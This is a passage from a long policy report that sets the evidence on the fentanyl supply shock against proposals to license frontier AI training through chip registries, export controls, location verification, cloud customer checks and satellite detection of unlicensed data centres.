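The best evidence against the sceptics is a January 2026 paper in *Science*, in which Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues argued that the fentanyl trade had suffered a supply shock, a sudden and large loss of supply, from about the middle of 2023. They suggested, less confidently, that Chinese action against precursor sellers had caused it. Synthetic opioid deaths fell to 47,735 in 2024, about a third below the year before, according to figures in Liu's (2026) testimony to Congress.

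The team combined several kinds of evidence. The purity of fentanyl powder tested by the DEA fell from about 25% in mid-2023 to 11% by the end of 2024. Seizures fell by 37%. Reddit posts complaining of fentanyl shortages rose in July 2023, spiked later that year and stayed high in 2024, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026).

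Fentanyl deaths fell in Canada and the United States at about the same time, although the two countries have different health policies. American border enforcement and Mexican cartel wars should have had little effect on Canada's supply, because Canadian criminals make most of the fentanyl sold there. But both countries' supplies relied on Chinese precursors.

Each piece of evidence has a weakness. Reddit users are not typical of people who take fentanyl. A senior American drug enforcement official told Inter-American Dialogue that seizures had fallen partly because the Trump administration had moved agents to immigration work, but the 37% drop came before Trump returned to office. Lower purity does not mean fewer bags on the street, as Filter points out, but if the same number of bags each contain half as much fentanyl, the supply of fentanyl has halved.

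The street price did not rise, though shortages usually raise prices. Demand may have fallen too, or dealers may have diluted the drug instead of charging more, as methamphetamine dealers apparently did after the 1995 closures.

China's part is the least certain. Presidents Biden and Xi announced their agreement on precursors at a summit in November 2023, months after deaths had begun to fall. Keith Humphreys, one of the paper's authors, thinks China may have started its crackdown before the announcement. A former American official writing for Carnegie India (2026) confirms that months of quiet diplomacy preceded the summit, but that does not show that China had begun closing suppliers. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts that China acted early, because relations were tense and Beijing would have wanted credit for any action. China's embassy says that the government shut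 down 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025, but those closures came too late to explain the start of the decline.

### The replies

In the most detailed reply, *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (September 2026), Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose. They compared the DEA's national purity figures with fentanyl deaths in each region, first as purity rose and then as it fell.

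| | July 2022 to September 2023 | October 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| National powder purity | Up 102% | Down 55% |
| Deaths per head, Northeast | Down 20% | Down 49% |
| Deaths per head, Midwest | Down 45% | Down 48% |
| Deaths per head, South | Down 15% | Down 47% |
| Deaths per head, West | Up 9% | Down 44% |

Only the West fit the expected pattern in both periods. The researchers also showed that two unrelated trends can easily appear linked. The *Science* paper had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths. Over the same years, deaths had a correlation of 0.63 with consumer price inflation, which cannot directly cause an overdose. After the researchers adjusted for the shared trend, the correlation with inflation became negative.

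This is a serious objection to the purity evidence, but a weaker one to the idea of a shortage. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the DEA's figures are unreliable because in 2023 and 2024 the agency concentrated on testing large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer. If so, the apparent doubling of purity may be partly a result of which seizures were tested, and its failure to match deaths is weak evidence about the real supply. Their study periods were also only 12 and 15 months long, too short to detect a modest effect reliably.

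Their argument about timing is stronger. Dasgupta counts 45 states where the overdose death rate peaked before mid-2023, so a shock that began in 2023 cannot have started the decline in most of the country. Reuter's side answers that after the shock, deaths fell faster in states already past their peak and began to fall in states where they had still been rising.

Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, instead measured the share of drug seizures that contained fentanyl. That share fell from 28.8% to 23.2% while opioid deaths halved. They estimated that this change was associated with about 340 fewer deaths a month, only 9.2% of the decline. But their measure counts weak and strong fentanyl the same, so it would not detect a shortage if dealers responded by diluting the drug.

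Other explanations have gaps as well. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, looked at naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Among ambulance calls involving naloxone, the share in which somebody had already given it rose only from about 16% to 20%, while the number of calls fell by 25 to 30%, so apparently fewer people were overdosing. Changes to the rules on buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction, brought in many new prescribers but few extra patients. Midgette and Reuter give more weight to the spread of xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that dealers mix with fentanyl, because some users respond by taking less. Reuter is defending his own paper here, but he concedes that the decline remains largely a puzzle.

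Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal of the University of Pittsburgh had earlier credited Chinese controls on a related drug for a dip in overdose deaths in 2018. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they now suspect that the pandemic pushed deaths above a long-term trend and that deaths have since returned to it. But Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026), in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve*, found that deaths in 2024 had fallen well below that trend, so a return to it cannot fully explain the decline.

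A supply disruption probably caused part of the decline, but nobody has established how much. Even a partial effect casts doubt on the claim that displacement is always quick and complete. Caulkins, who has long studied how traffickers adapt, told Inter-American Dialogue that their failure to find another source was "a puzzle".

They may now be solving it in some places. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, used urine tests of people in addiction treatment. In the western states, fentanyl concentrations fell by 59% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268% over the next two years, to about 50% above their early 2023 level. Evidence from death scenes there also shows powder replacing weaker counterfeit pills. In the other three regions, concentrations in the third quarter of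 2026 were still between 34% and 65% below their early 2023 levels.

Nationally, overdose deaths fell by another 12% in the year to March 2026, although they rose in 430 counties (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*). Even if supply recovers everywhere, the people who survived the shortage will have gained from it, so a temporary disruption can be worthwhile if what follows is not much worse.

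### Would licensing AI concentrate power?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, applied a version of the displacement argument to AI in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to Anderljung and colleagues' proposals for frontier AI. He distinguishes using a model through a restricted service from holding its weights. Somebody with the weights can adapt the model to any purpose, including harmful ones, and he argues that licensing would leave that full access to a few companies.

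Everyone else who wanted power or profit would then have a strong reason to get full access too. Some would use bribery or blackmail to steal the weights. Others would train their own model, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million, an amount thousands of large companies could afford. They could not lawfully offer the model to the public, so they would keep it for themselves. On this account, licensing moves dangerous models out of public view instead of stopping them, and the public loses the chance to study them or build defences.

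Howard would rather regulate the use of AI than its development. He suggests protecting sensitive equipment, such as DNA printers, and requiring operators to disclose when they connect AI to critical systems. He argues that a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it, and that most people would use open models to create and protect.

Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They accept that sector-specific rules are useful but expect them to leave some of the most severe risks uncovered. Their point about unexpected capabilities is also a reason to test models before deployment. On secrecy, supporters of licensing can add that a licence may require its holder to protect model weights from theft, which an unregulated company might neglect.

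The argument about concentration is stronger, because a licence does make it harder for new competitors to enter. But Howard's own essay lists other causes, including Google's data and its own chips, which would remain without licensing. A high compute threshold would also exempt most developers. The deeper disagreement is about whether open access helps attackers or defenders more. If one person with an open model could start an epidemic, the good intentions of a million other users would not help much. Howard's approach looks better if the likely harms are smaller and easier to repair.

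### Chips and uranium

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives three reasons against comparing AI chips with nuclear material, as supporters of strict controls often do. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Governments cannot withhold any AI input the way they can withhold enriched uranium, because smugglers already move chips and rival manufacturers may catch up. AI's strategic value also grows gradually, whereas even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

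thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, explains why the breadth of uses matters. A government can monitor a reactor's uranium without watching the households that use its electricity. Chips are themselves the general-purpose tool, so strict control of them would intrude on everyone who computes with them. The essay's author, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while preserving privacy and concluded that there was probably none.

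Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that nuclear-style governance may suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. This gives supporters of licensing a partial answer. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so it seems to meet the last two conditions better than ordinary computing does. A rule limited to very large clusters would exempt almost all computer users.

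The nuclear record also shows that a regime can limit the spread of a technology even when some producers evade it. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, though dozens could have, and one of the ten gave them up. If AI's value does grow gradually, keeping an unlicensed developer a generation behind would reduce the danger even if the developer kept working.

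### Single points of control

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American chip controls change the methods developers use but will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Smugglers move chips through third countries, and developers short of chips have found ways to get more from the ones they have. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model despite the controls. The article therefore concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

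Supporters of licensing can accept most of this, because the article's remedy is more controls. It proposes compute thresholds for training, limits on who can run powerful models and at what scale, and checks on cloud customers, since these are harder to evade together than singly. It also accepts that export controls seem to have limited Chinese companies' computing resources. China is much harder to restrict than most unlicensed developers would be, because a company hiding from its own government has no state to protect it or domestic chip industry to supply it. A developer that moved abroad with a government's backing might have both, and Chatham House warns that evasion tends to happen in the gaps between national regimes.

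### Abuse of enforcement powers

The last objection would hold even if enforcement worked perfectly. Thedavidsj argues that whoever controlled the world's compute would have enormous power, and that a government sliding away from democracy could use that power to stay in office permanently. Howard worries similarly about a licensing board that decides who may build the most powerful technology in the world. Both could cite the access and threshold-setting powers in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as an example.

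Supporters of licensing can reply that doing nothing may also concentrate power. Howard himself warns that groups with full access to the best models could become more powerful than any state. Supporters can also design narrower powers that limit inspections to large facilities and let companies appeal to a court, as the stalled Senate draft would have done. Thedavidsj accepts some export controls and customer checks, so part of this dispute is about how strict the rules should be.

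Written limits are not enough, however, because safety procedures can be skipped, as they were in Peru's drug-flight programme. An AI licensing authority would need safety monitors like those in the later Colombian programme, who could halt an operation and did not answer to the officials they were watching.

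## Can AI chips be controlled better than drug chemicals?

Precursor controls hurt methamphetamine producers most when they removed a few bulk suppliers, as the 1995 closures did. The controls became much less effective once Mexican laboratories adopted a process that did not need cold-medicine ingredients. Supporters of chip controls expect them to work as well as the early precursor controls and to be harder to get around, because fewer companies can make AI chips than precursor chemicals and nobody has yet trained a frontier model without large numbers of these chips.

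The usual argument that AI chips can be controlled comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that the other inputs to AI are hard to control because anyone with a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can give away a copy and keep the original, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Large training runs are also detectable, because they often need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and compute is easy to measure. A small number of firms also dominate several steps in making the chips.

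According to the paper, compute controls are not sufficient because better algorithms and hardware will weaken them, some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and the controls give people a reason to divert chips or build a separate supply chain. Its 19 co-authors disagree about which of the mechanisms they describe would be desirable.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, but other companies make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of the most advanced processors, using machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes those machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory.

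TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package. Koopmanschap and Barten write in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that they know of no alternative to this packaging at a comparable scale or yield. Server makers build the packages into servers, often eight in each, and sell the servers to data centres.

Methamphetamine's ingredients also came from a concentrated source, nine plants by the Oregonian's count, but chip factories are harder to replace. A chemist can make the same drug by another route with fairly ordinary equipment, whereas a rival to TSMC would need years of work, tens of billions of dollars and extremely specialised machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and expect it to remain so for some years. They conclude that governments could track every new chip from the factory to its data centre and, in the worst case,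 halt production at a handful of sites.

That conclusion covers only technical feasibility. Halting production would hurt lawful customers as well as unlicensed ones, so a government could hardly threaten a halt over one missing shipment. The chokepoints are also spread across several countries. The United States applies its export rules to many foreign products made with American technology, which gives it influence over factories abroad. A regulator in another country would need help from the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.

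### Property by property

| Property | Drug precursors | Advanced AI chips | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Nine plants for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine; many for other chemicals | One main fabricator, three memory makers | Chips |
| Substitutes | Other chemical routes, designer precursors | Older or rival chips, more efficient training | Chips, for now |
| Lawful uses | Medicine and industry | Commercial AI and science | Neither |
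| Value | A few dollars a packet | Tens of thousands of dollars each | Unclear |
| Identity | Batch number on the container | Serial number for each chip | Chips |
| Used up in production | Yes | No | Precursors |
| Working life | One batch of drugs | Several years | Precursors |
| Use at a distance | Impossible | Routine | Precursors |

Almost all purchases of drug chemicals and AI chips are lawful. Pharmacists had to pick out members of smurfing rings, who each bought small amounts of cold medicine to supply meth producers, from millions of people with colds. Most AI chips, however, go to a fairly small number of companies, and a seller can check whether a customer has a building and a power supply to match its order.

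The high price of AI chips both helps and hinders control. About 3,200 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in three months. At $30,000 each, they would cost nearly $100 million, and spending that much leaves traces in banks and company accounts. But the high price also lets a smuggler make a large profit on a single server.

Once sold, chips are harder to control than drug chemicals because they can be reused. A methamphetamine laboratory uses up its ephedrine and has to keep buying more, so a cut in supply can reduce its output within weeks. The owner of those 3,200 chips could complete 20 such runs in five years without buying another chip. A ban on new sales would not stop this owner, so a licensing authority would need to know who had bought chips years before the licensing law existed.

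Durability does help inspectors, who can check the same chip every year. Older chips also fall behind newer ones, so an owner who cannot buy more will find it harder to match the leading developers. This lag offers less protection if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, because old chips can still reach that level, and better algorithms may help them reach it sooner.

Better algorithms are the closest parallel to the Mexican producers' new process because they reduce the need for the controlled input. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that authorities will have to lower compute thresholds over time. They also expect advances in hardware and in training over slower connections to make a given threshold harder to enforce. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips, which would be much more like cold tablets because they have millions of ordinary buyers.

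A developer can also rent chips without possessing them. Drug producers must have a chemical in hand to use it, so precursor law offers little guidance on rentals. A chip regime has to cover data centre customers as well as hardware buyers.

### How many chips have a known owner?

Epoch AI, a research group, has used public information to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

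Far fewer chips have a known location. The facilities that Epoch AI has identified hold about 3 million chips, only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for data centres large and visible enough to verify from public sources, so a government with access to sales records and electricity accounts should be able to locate many more.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If each were equivalent to an H100, they could form about 300 clusters of 3,200 chips. Most are probably scattered among small firms, universities and resellers, but the ownership figures cannot rule out a large hidden cluster.

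This is still an impressive result for researchers with no power to demand records. A drug agency could not count ephedrine the same way, because people have already consumed most of it.

### Export controls as a live test

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and these controls are the closest thing to a trial of chip licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences.

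The rules have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 chip to China, at a time when prosecutors were charging people with smuggling it.

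Nobody has a reliable figure for how many AI chips are smuggled. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is less than 1% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, a loss rate that a drug agency would consider very low for ephedrine. But 140,000 H100s would fill more than 40 clusters of 3,200, so even this small share could supply many training runs.

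Prosecutors have brought larger cases over time. In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida over the export of about 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and attempts to export newer ones. The next month, prosecutors in Texas announced that Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export.

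In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of NBC reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If servers cost about $40,000 per chip, that sum would buy roughly 60,000 chips. The charges are allegations, and a case this large could mean either that investigators are catching more of the trade or that the trade has grown.

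Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the clearest confirmation of smuggling when he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that advanced Nvidia chips had reached China this way. In his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

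McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers the number of missing chips the most important fact the hearings could have established, but Huang did not give it. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them to China, and got no clear answer. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, yet Megaspeed kept receiving chips. Huang says he did not believe at the time that it was diverting them.

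McGuire sees the affair as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. The DEA could suspend a drug wholesaler and inspect its stock. A chip maker can refuse to sell its chips, but it has no power to search someone else's warehouse.

Export controls are an imperfect test of a licensing regime. They restrict companies in a country whose government wants the chips, whereas most governments with a licensing law would try to enforce it. But export officers only have to establish where a chip went and who uses it, while a licensing authority would also need to know whether the owner was training a model above the threshold.

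### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Sastry and colleagues list an international registry as one possible mechanism. The factory would make the first entry, and the seller and buyer would each report any transfer. In Koopmanschap and Barten's version, the record starts at fabrication and continues through testing, packaging and installation, and authorities normally refuse transfers out of the monitored system.

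A registry that relied on owners' reports would have the weaknesses of the American aircraft register, so inspectors would have to compare the records with each other and with the machines. If a packaging plant completed 100,000 chips and its customers registered 98,000, somebody would have to explain the other 2,000. FDA inspectors uncovered the Harbin relabelling in a similar way.

Software can also estimate where a chip is without anyone visiting it, a check that aircraft and chemicals do not allow. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres from the server. Several servers in known places can narrow the area.

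Location verification will usually show which country a chip is in but not which building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That could leave doubt about whether a chip was in Singapore or across the water in Malaysia. An authority looking for an unlicensed developer inside its own borders would need to get an address from the registry.

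Nvidia already has a tool for locating its chips, called Fleet Intelligence. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date.

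The tool now covers the equivalent of about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips, although not all of those are Nvidia's and many are in American data centres. As with AIS on fishing boats, a missing signal will mean little until most chips transmit their location. Even then, some chips would stop transmitting because they had broken down or were in storage, so a lost signal would justify a visit rather than a penalty.

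### Checks on cloud customers

Customer checks would complement ownership registries by covering rented compute. Before renting out a large amount of compute, a cloud provider would establish who the customer is, who owns it and whether it has a licence to train. Drug wholesalers make similar checks on pharmacies.

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop companies from renting chips abroad that they could not lawfully import (BIS 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

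The rule sets the limit at 12 million points of total processing performance, which combines the speed of a chip's calculations with their precision. An H100 has nearly 16,000 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that operate as a linked whole count together towards it. A cluster at the limit would need more than a year for a training run of 10^25 operations, so the limit looks low enough to cover nearly any customer training a frontier model.

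The rule also covers existing arrangements, which matters because the chips are already in place. Data centres that were over the limit before publication have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

Nvidia also runs its own checks. Faisal relays a report from The Information that the company now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates chips. It can take the chips back if the data centre falls behind schedule. This pressure works because chips are scarce, and a neocloud that refuses may have to wait behind one that agrees. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will lose much of that leverage.

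These checks burden lawful customers. Nvidia learns who rents from its buyers, which is valuable commercial information, and Sastry and colleagues list leaks of such information among the risks of governing compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing. Drug regulators had no equivalent way to spare ordinary buyers.

A provider can also check a customer's nationality more easily than its purpose. It can look up where a company has its headquarters, but if two American companies rent the same number of chips, one may be training a new model while the other uses an old one to answer customers' questions. A licensing regime could ask providers to require a licence number for large orders, much as hospitals check drug suppliers against the FDA's register. Someone would still have to check that customers without a licence did only work that doesn't require one.

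### Chip bills in the defence package

Congress is close to putting some of these controls into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Leaders of both chambers have since agreed to add three chip bills to the final package. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The final text had not appeared by 4 December.

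| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, with 150 days for allies to align their rules |

The MATCH Act most resembles closing a bulk supplier, because it targets the machines that all later chip production depends on. The Chip Security Act is closest to a registry. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips. These could be software, hardware features or periodic audits at the customer's site.

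In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. If a company knows when the auditors are coming, the audit shows only what is in the building that day. The point is sound, and the department could address it by making visits unannounced. Rehman also thinks a year is too long when AI is moving so fast.

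The industry has objected for the opposite reason. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that they put nothing in writing. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests Foster is right about at least the basic technology.

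The committee's text applies to chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would do little about an unlicensed developer in Texas who bought American chips from an American seller. A licensing regime would also need a domestic registry that includes chips bought before the law took effect.

### What an audited count would show

The main uncertainty is how many chips are missing, and governments could measure that. Auditors would begin with TSMC's packaging records and subtract the chips that failed tests or that owners scrapped. They would then compare the remainder with sales records and owners' declarations, and visit a random sample of the declared sites to read serial numbers. McGuire wants investigators to do part of this now, by working with Nvidia and its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres in South-East Asia.

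If the records covered all 20.2 million frontier chips and auditors failed to find 20 of 1,000 chosen at random, the estimated missing share would be about 2%, with a plausible range of 1% to 3%, or roughly 200,000 to 600,000 chips. Finding all 1,000 would not prove that none were missing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 were missing, the auditors would have to find every chip in a random sample of about 3,000. Even then, up to 20,000 chips could be missing, enough for six clusters of 3,200.

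The auditors would also need to learn whether the missing chips were in one place. Twenty thousand chips in one warehouse could train a frontier model, but the same number spread over thousands of small owners would be a bookkeeping problem. Repeating the count each year would show whether new controls were reducing the losses or only recording them better.

Prices would be a cheaper check, as they were for the 1995 closures. If restricted chips sold in China for about the American price, the controls would probably be having little effect. A large and lasting premium would suggest a real shortage, although changes in demand would also move the price. Neither check would show whether the chips auditors had found were training an unlicensed model.

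## Can an unlicensed training run be found?

An authority has to look for secret data centres and for forbidden work inside known ones, and each search needs its own kind of evidence. If auditors discover that 20,000 AI chips are missing, somebody still has to find the building that holds them. An unlicensed developer might also rent chips in a data centre that inspectors have already visited, in which case no chips would be missing.

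### Three tasks and a breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break the rules must be under supervision. This gives an authority three tasks:

- Keep monitored facilities compliant, by checking what their chips are doing.
- Stop new chips going astray, by tracking them from the factory to a monitored facility.
- Find hidden capacity, meaning existing chips outside the monitored facilities.

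Tracking new chips makes hidden ones much easier to find. If no more chips can be diverted into hidden stocks, investigators only have to find those that owners failed to declare when the rules began. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they focused more on monitored facilities than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

For each task, the paper looks for the "enforcement breaking point", the size below which a violation is too small for the available methods to work. Suppose investigators can find a cluster of 10,000 chips but not one of 5,000. They can enforce the rules while a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train, but not after better algorithms halve that number.

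Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first check to fail as the threshold falls. Inspectors can check each chip in a monitored facility, so a lower threshold requires more inspections but doesn't weaken them. Chip tracking also works one chip at a time. Secret chip factories might become feasible if simpler chips were enough, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied. A smaller hidden data centre looks more like an ordinary building, so investigators have more buildings to check.

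### How small a data centre can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can no longer reliably identify data centres below about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. The main clue is cooling equipment. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a tower beside a small building is suspicious.

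The table shows how this clue disappears at smaller sizes. Its training times assume the same H100 speed as before, at which a run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days.

| H100-class chips | Power | Time for a run of 10^25 operations | Typical cooling | Data centres of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
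| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Eight years | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from one publicly available program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. The figure also applies only if nobody is hiding the site. If somebody is, they say, investigators cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

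Even if the figure is right, satellites could miss a run at the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. About 3,200 H100s could complete that run in three months while drawing only 3 or 4 MW. A run of 10^26 operations over the same period would need more than 30 MW, well within the range that satellites are thought to cover. Newer chips also do more work per watt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the same run would need only a quarter of the power after three years.

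A developer trying to match the industry's leaders would be much easier to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 MW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which must therefore match more than a million H100s. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth is making the largest training sites easier to find, although a run at a fixed compute threshold is becoming harder to detect.

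### What a public search has found

Epoch AI's search is the best available guide to what outsiders can find. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the share had reached 46% by 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The early figure was evidently low because Epoch had done little searching, not because of a limit of the method.

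The search usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. Researchers then look through satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch, for example, learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. Researchers searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found unknown Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's.

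Images can also show roughly how large a site is. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

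This record is encouraging for a licensing authority, but Epoch was mostly looking for sites whose owners had little reason to hide them, and an unlicensed developer would not publicize its site. Epoch also warns that it may miss obscure sites and many of those below 100 MW, although satellites are supposed to be reliable at 10 MW. Even a large site may lack the main clue, cooling fans, because some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside.

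Satellite images are probably more useful for checking what a company has declared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with company announcements at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. An inspector could use the same comparison to spot a building missing from a licence application. But the images cannot show which chips are inside or who is using them, and Epoch often cannot identify the user either.

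### Electricity, permits and purchases

Most data centres use a large, steady amount of electricity day and night, while an office building uses much less after dark. A utility can see this pattern in its billing records. But some factories, hospitals and refrigerated warehouses also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. A utility can therefore use its records to identify places to check, but not to establish that any of them is training AI.

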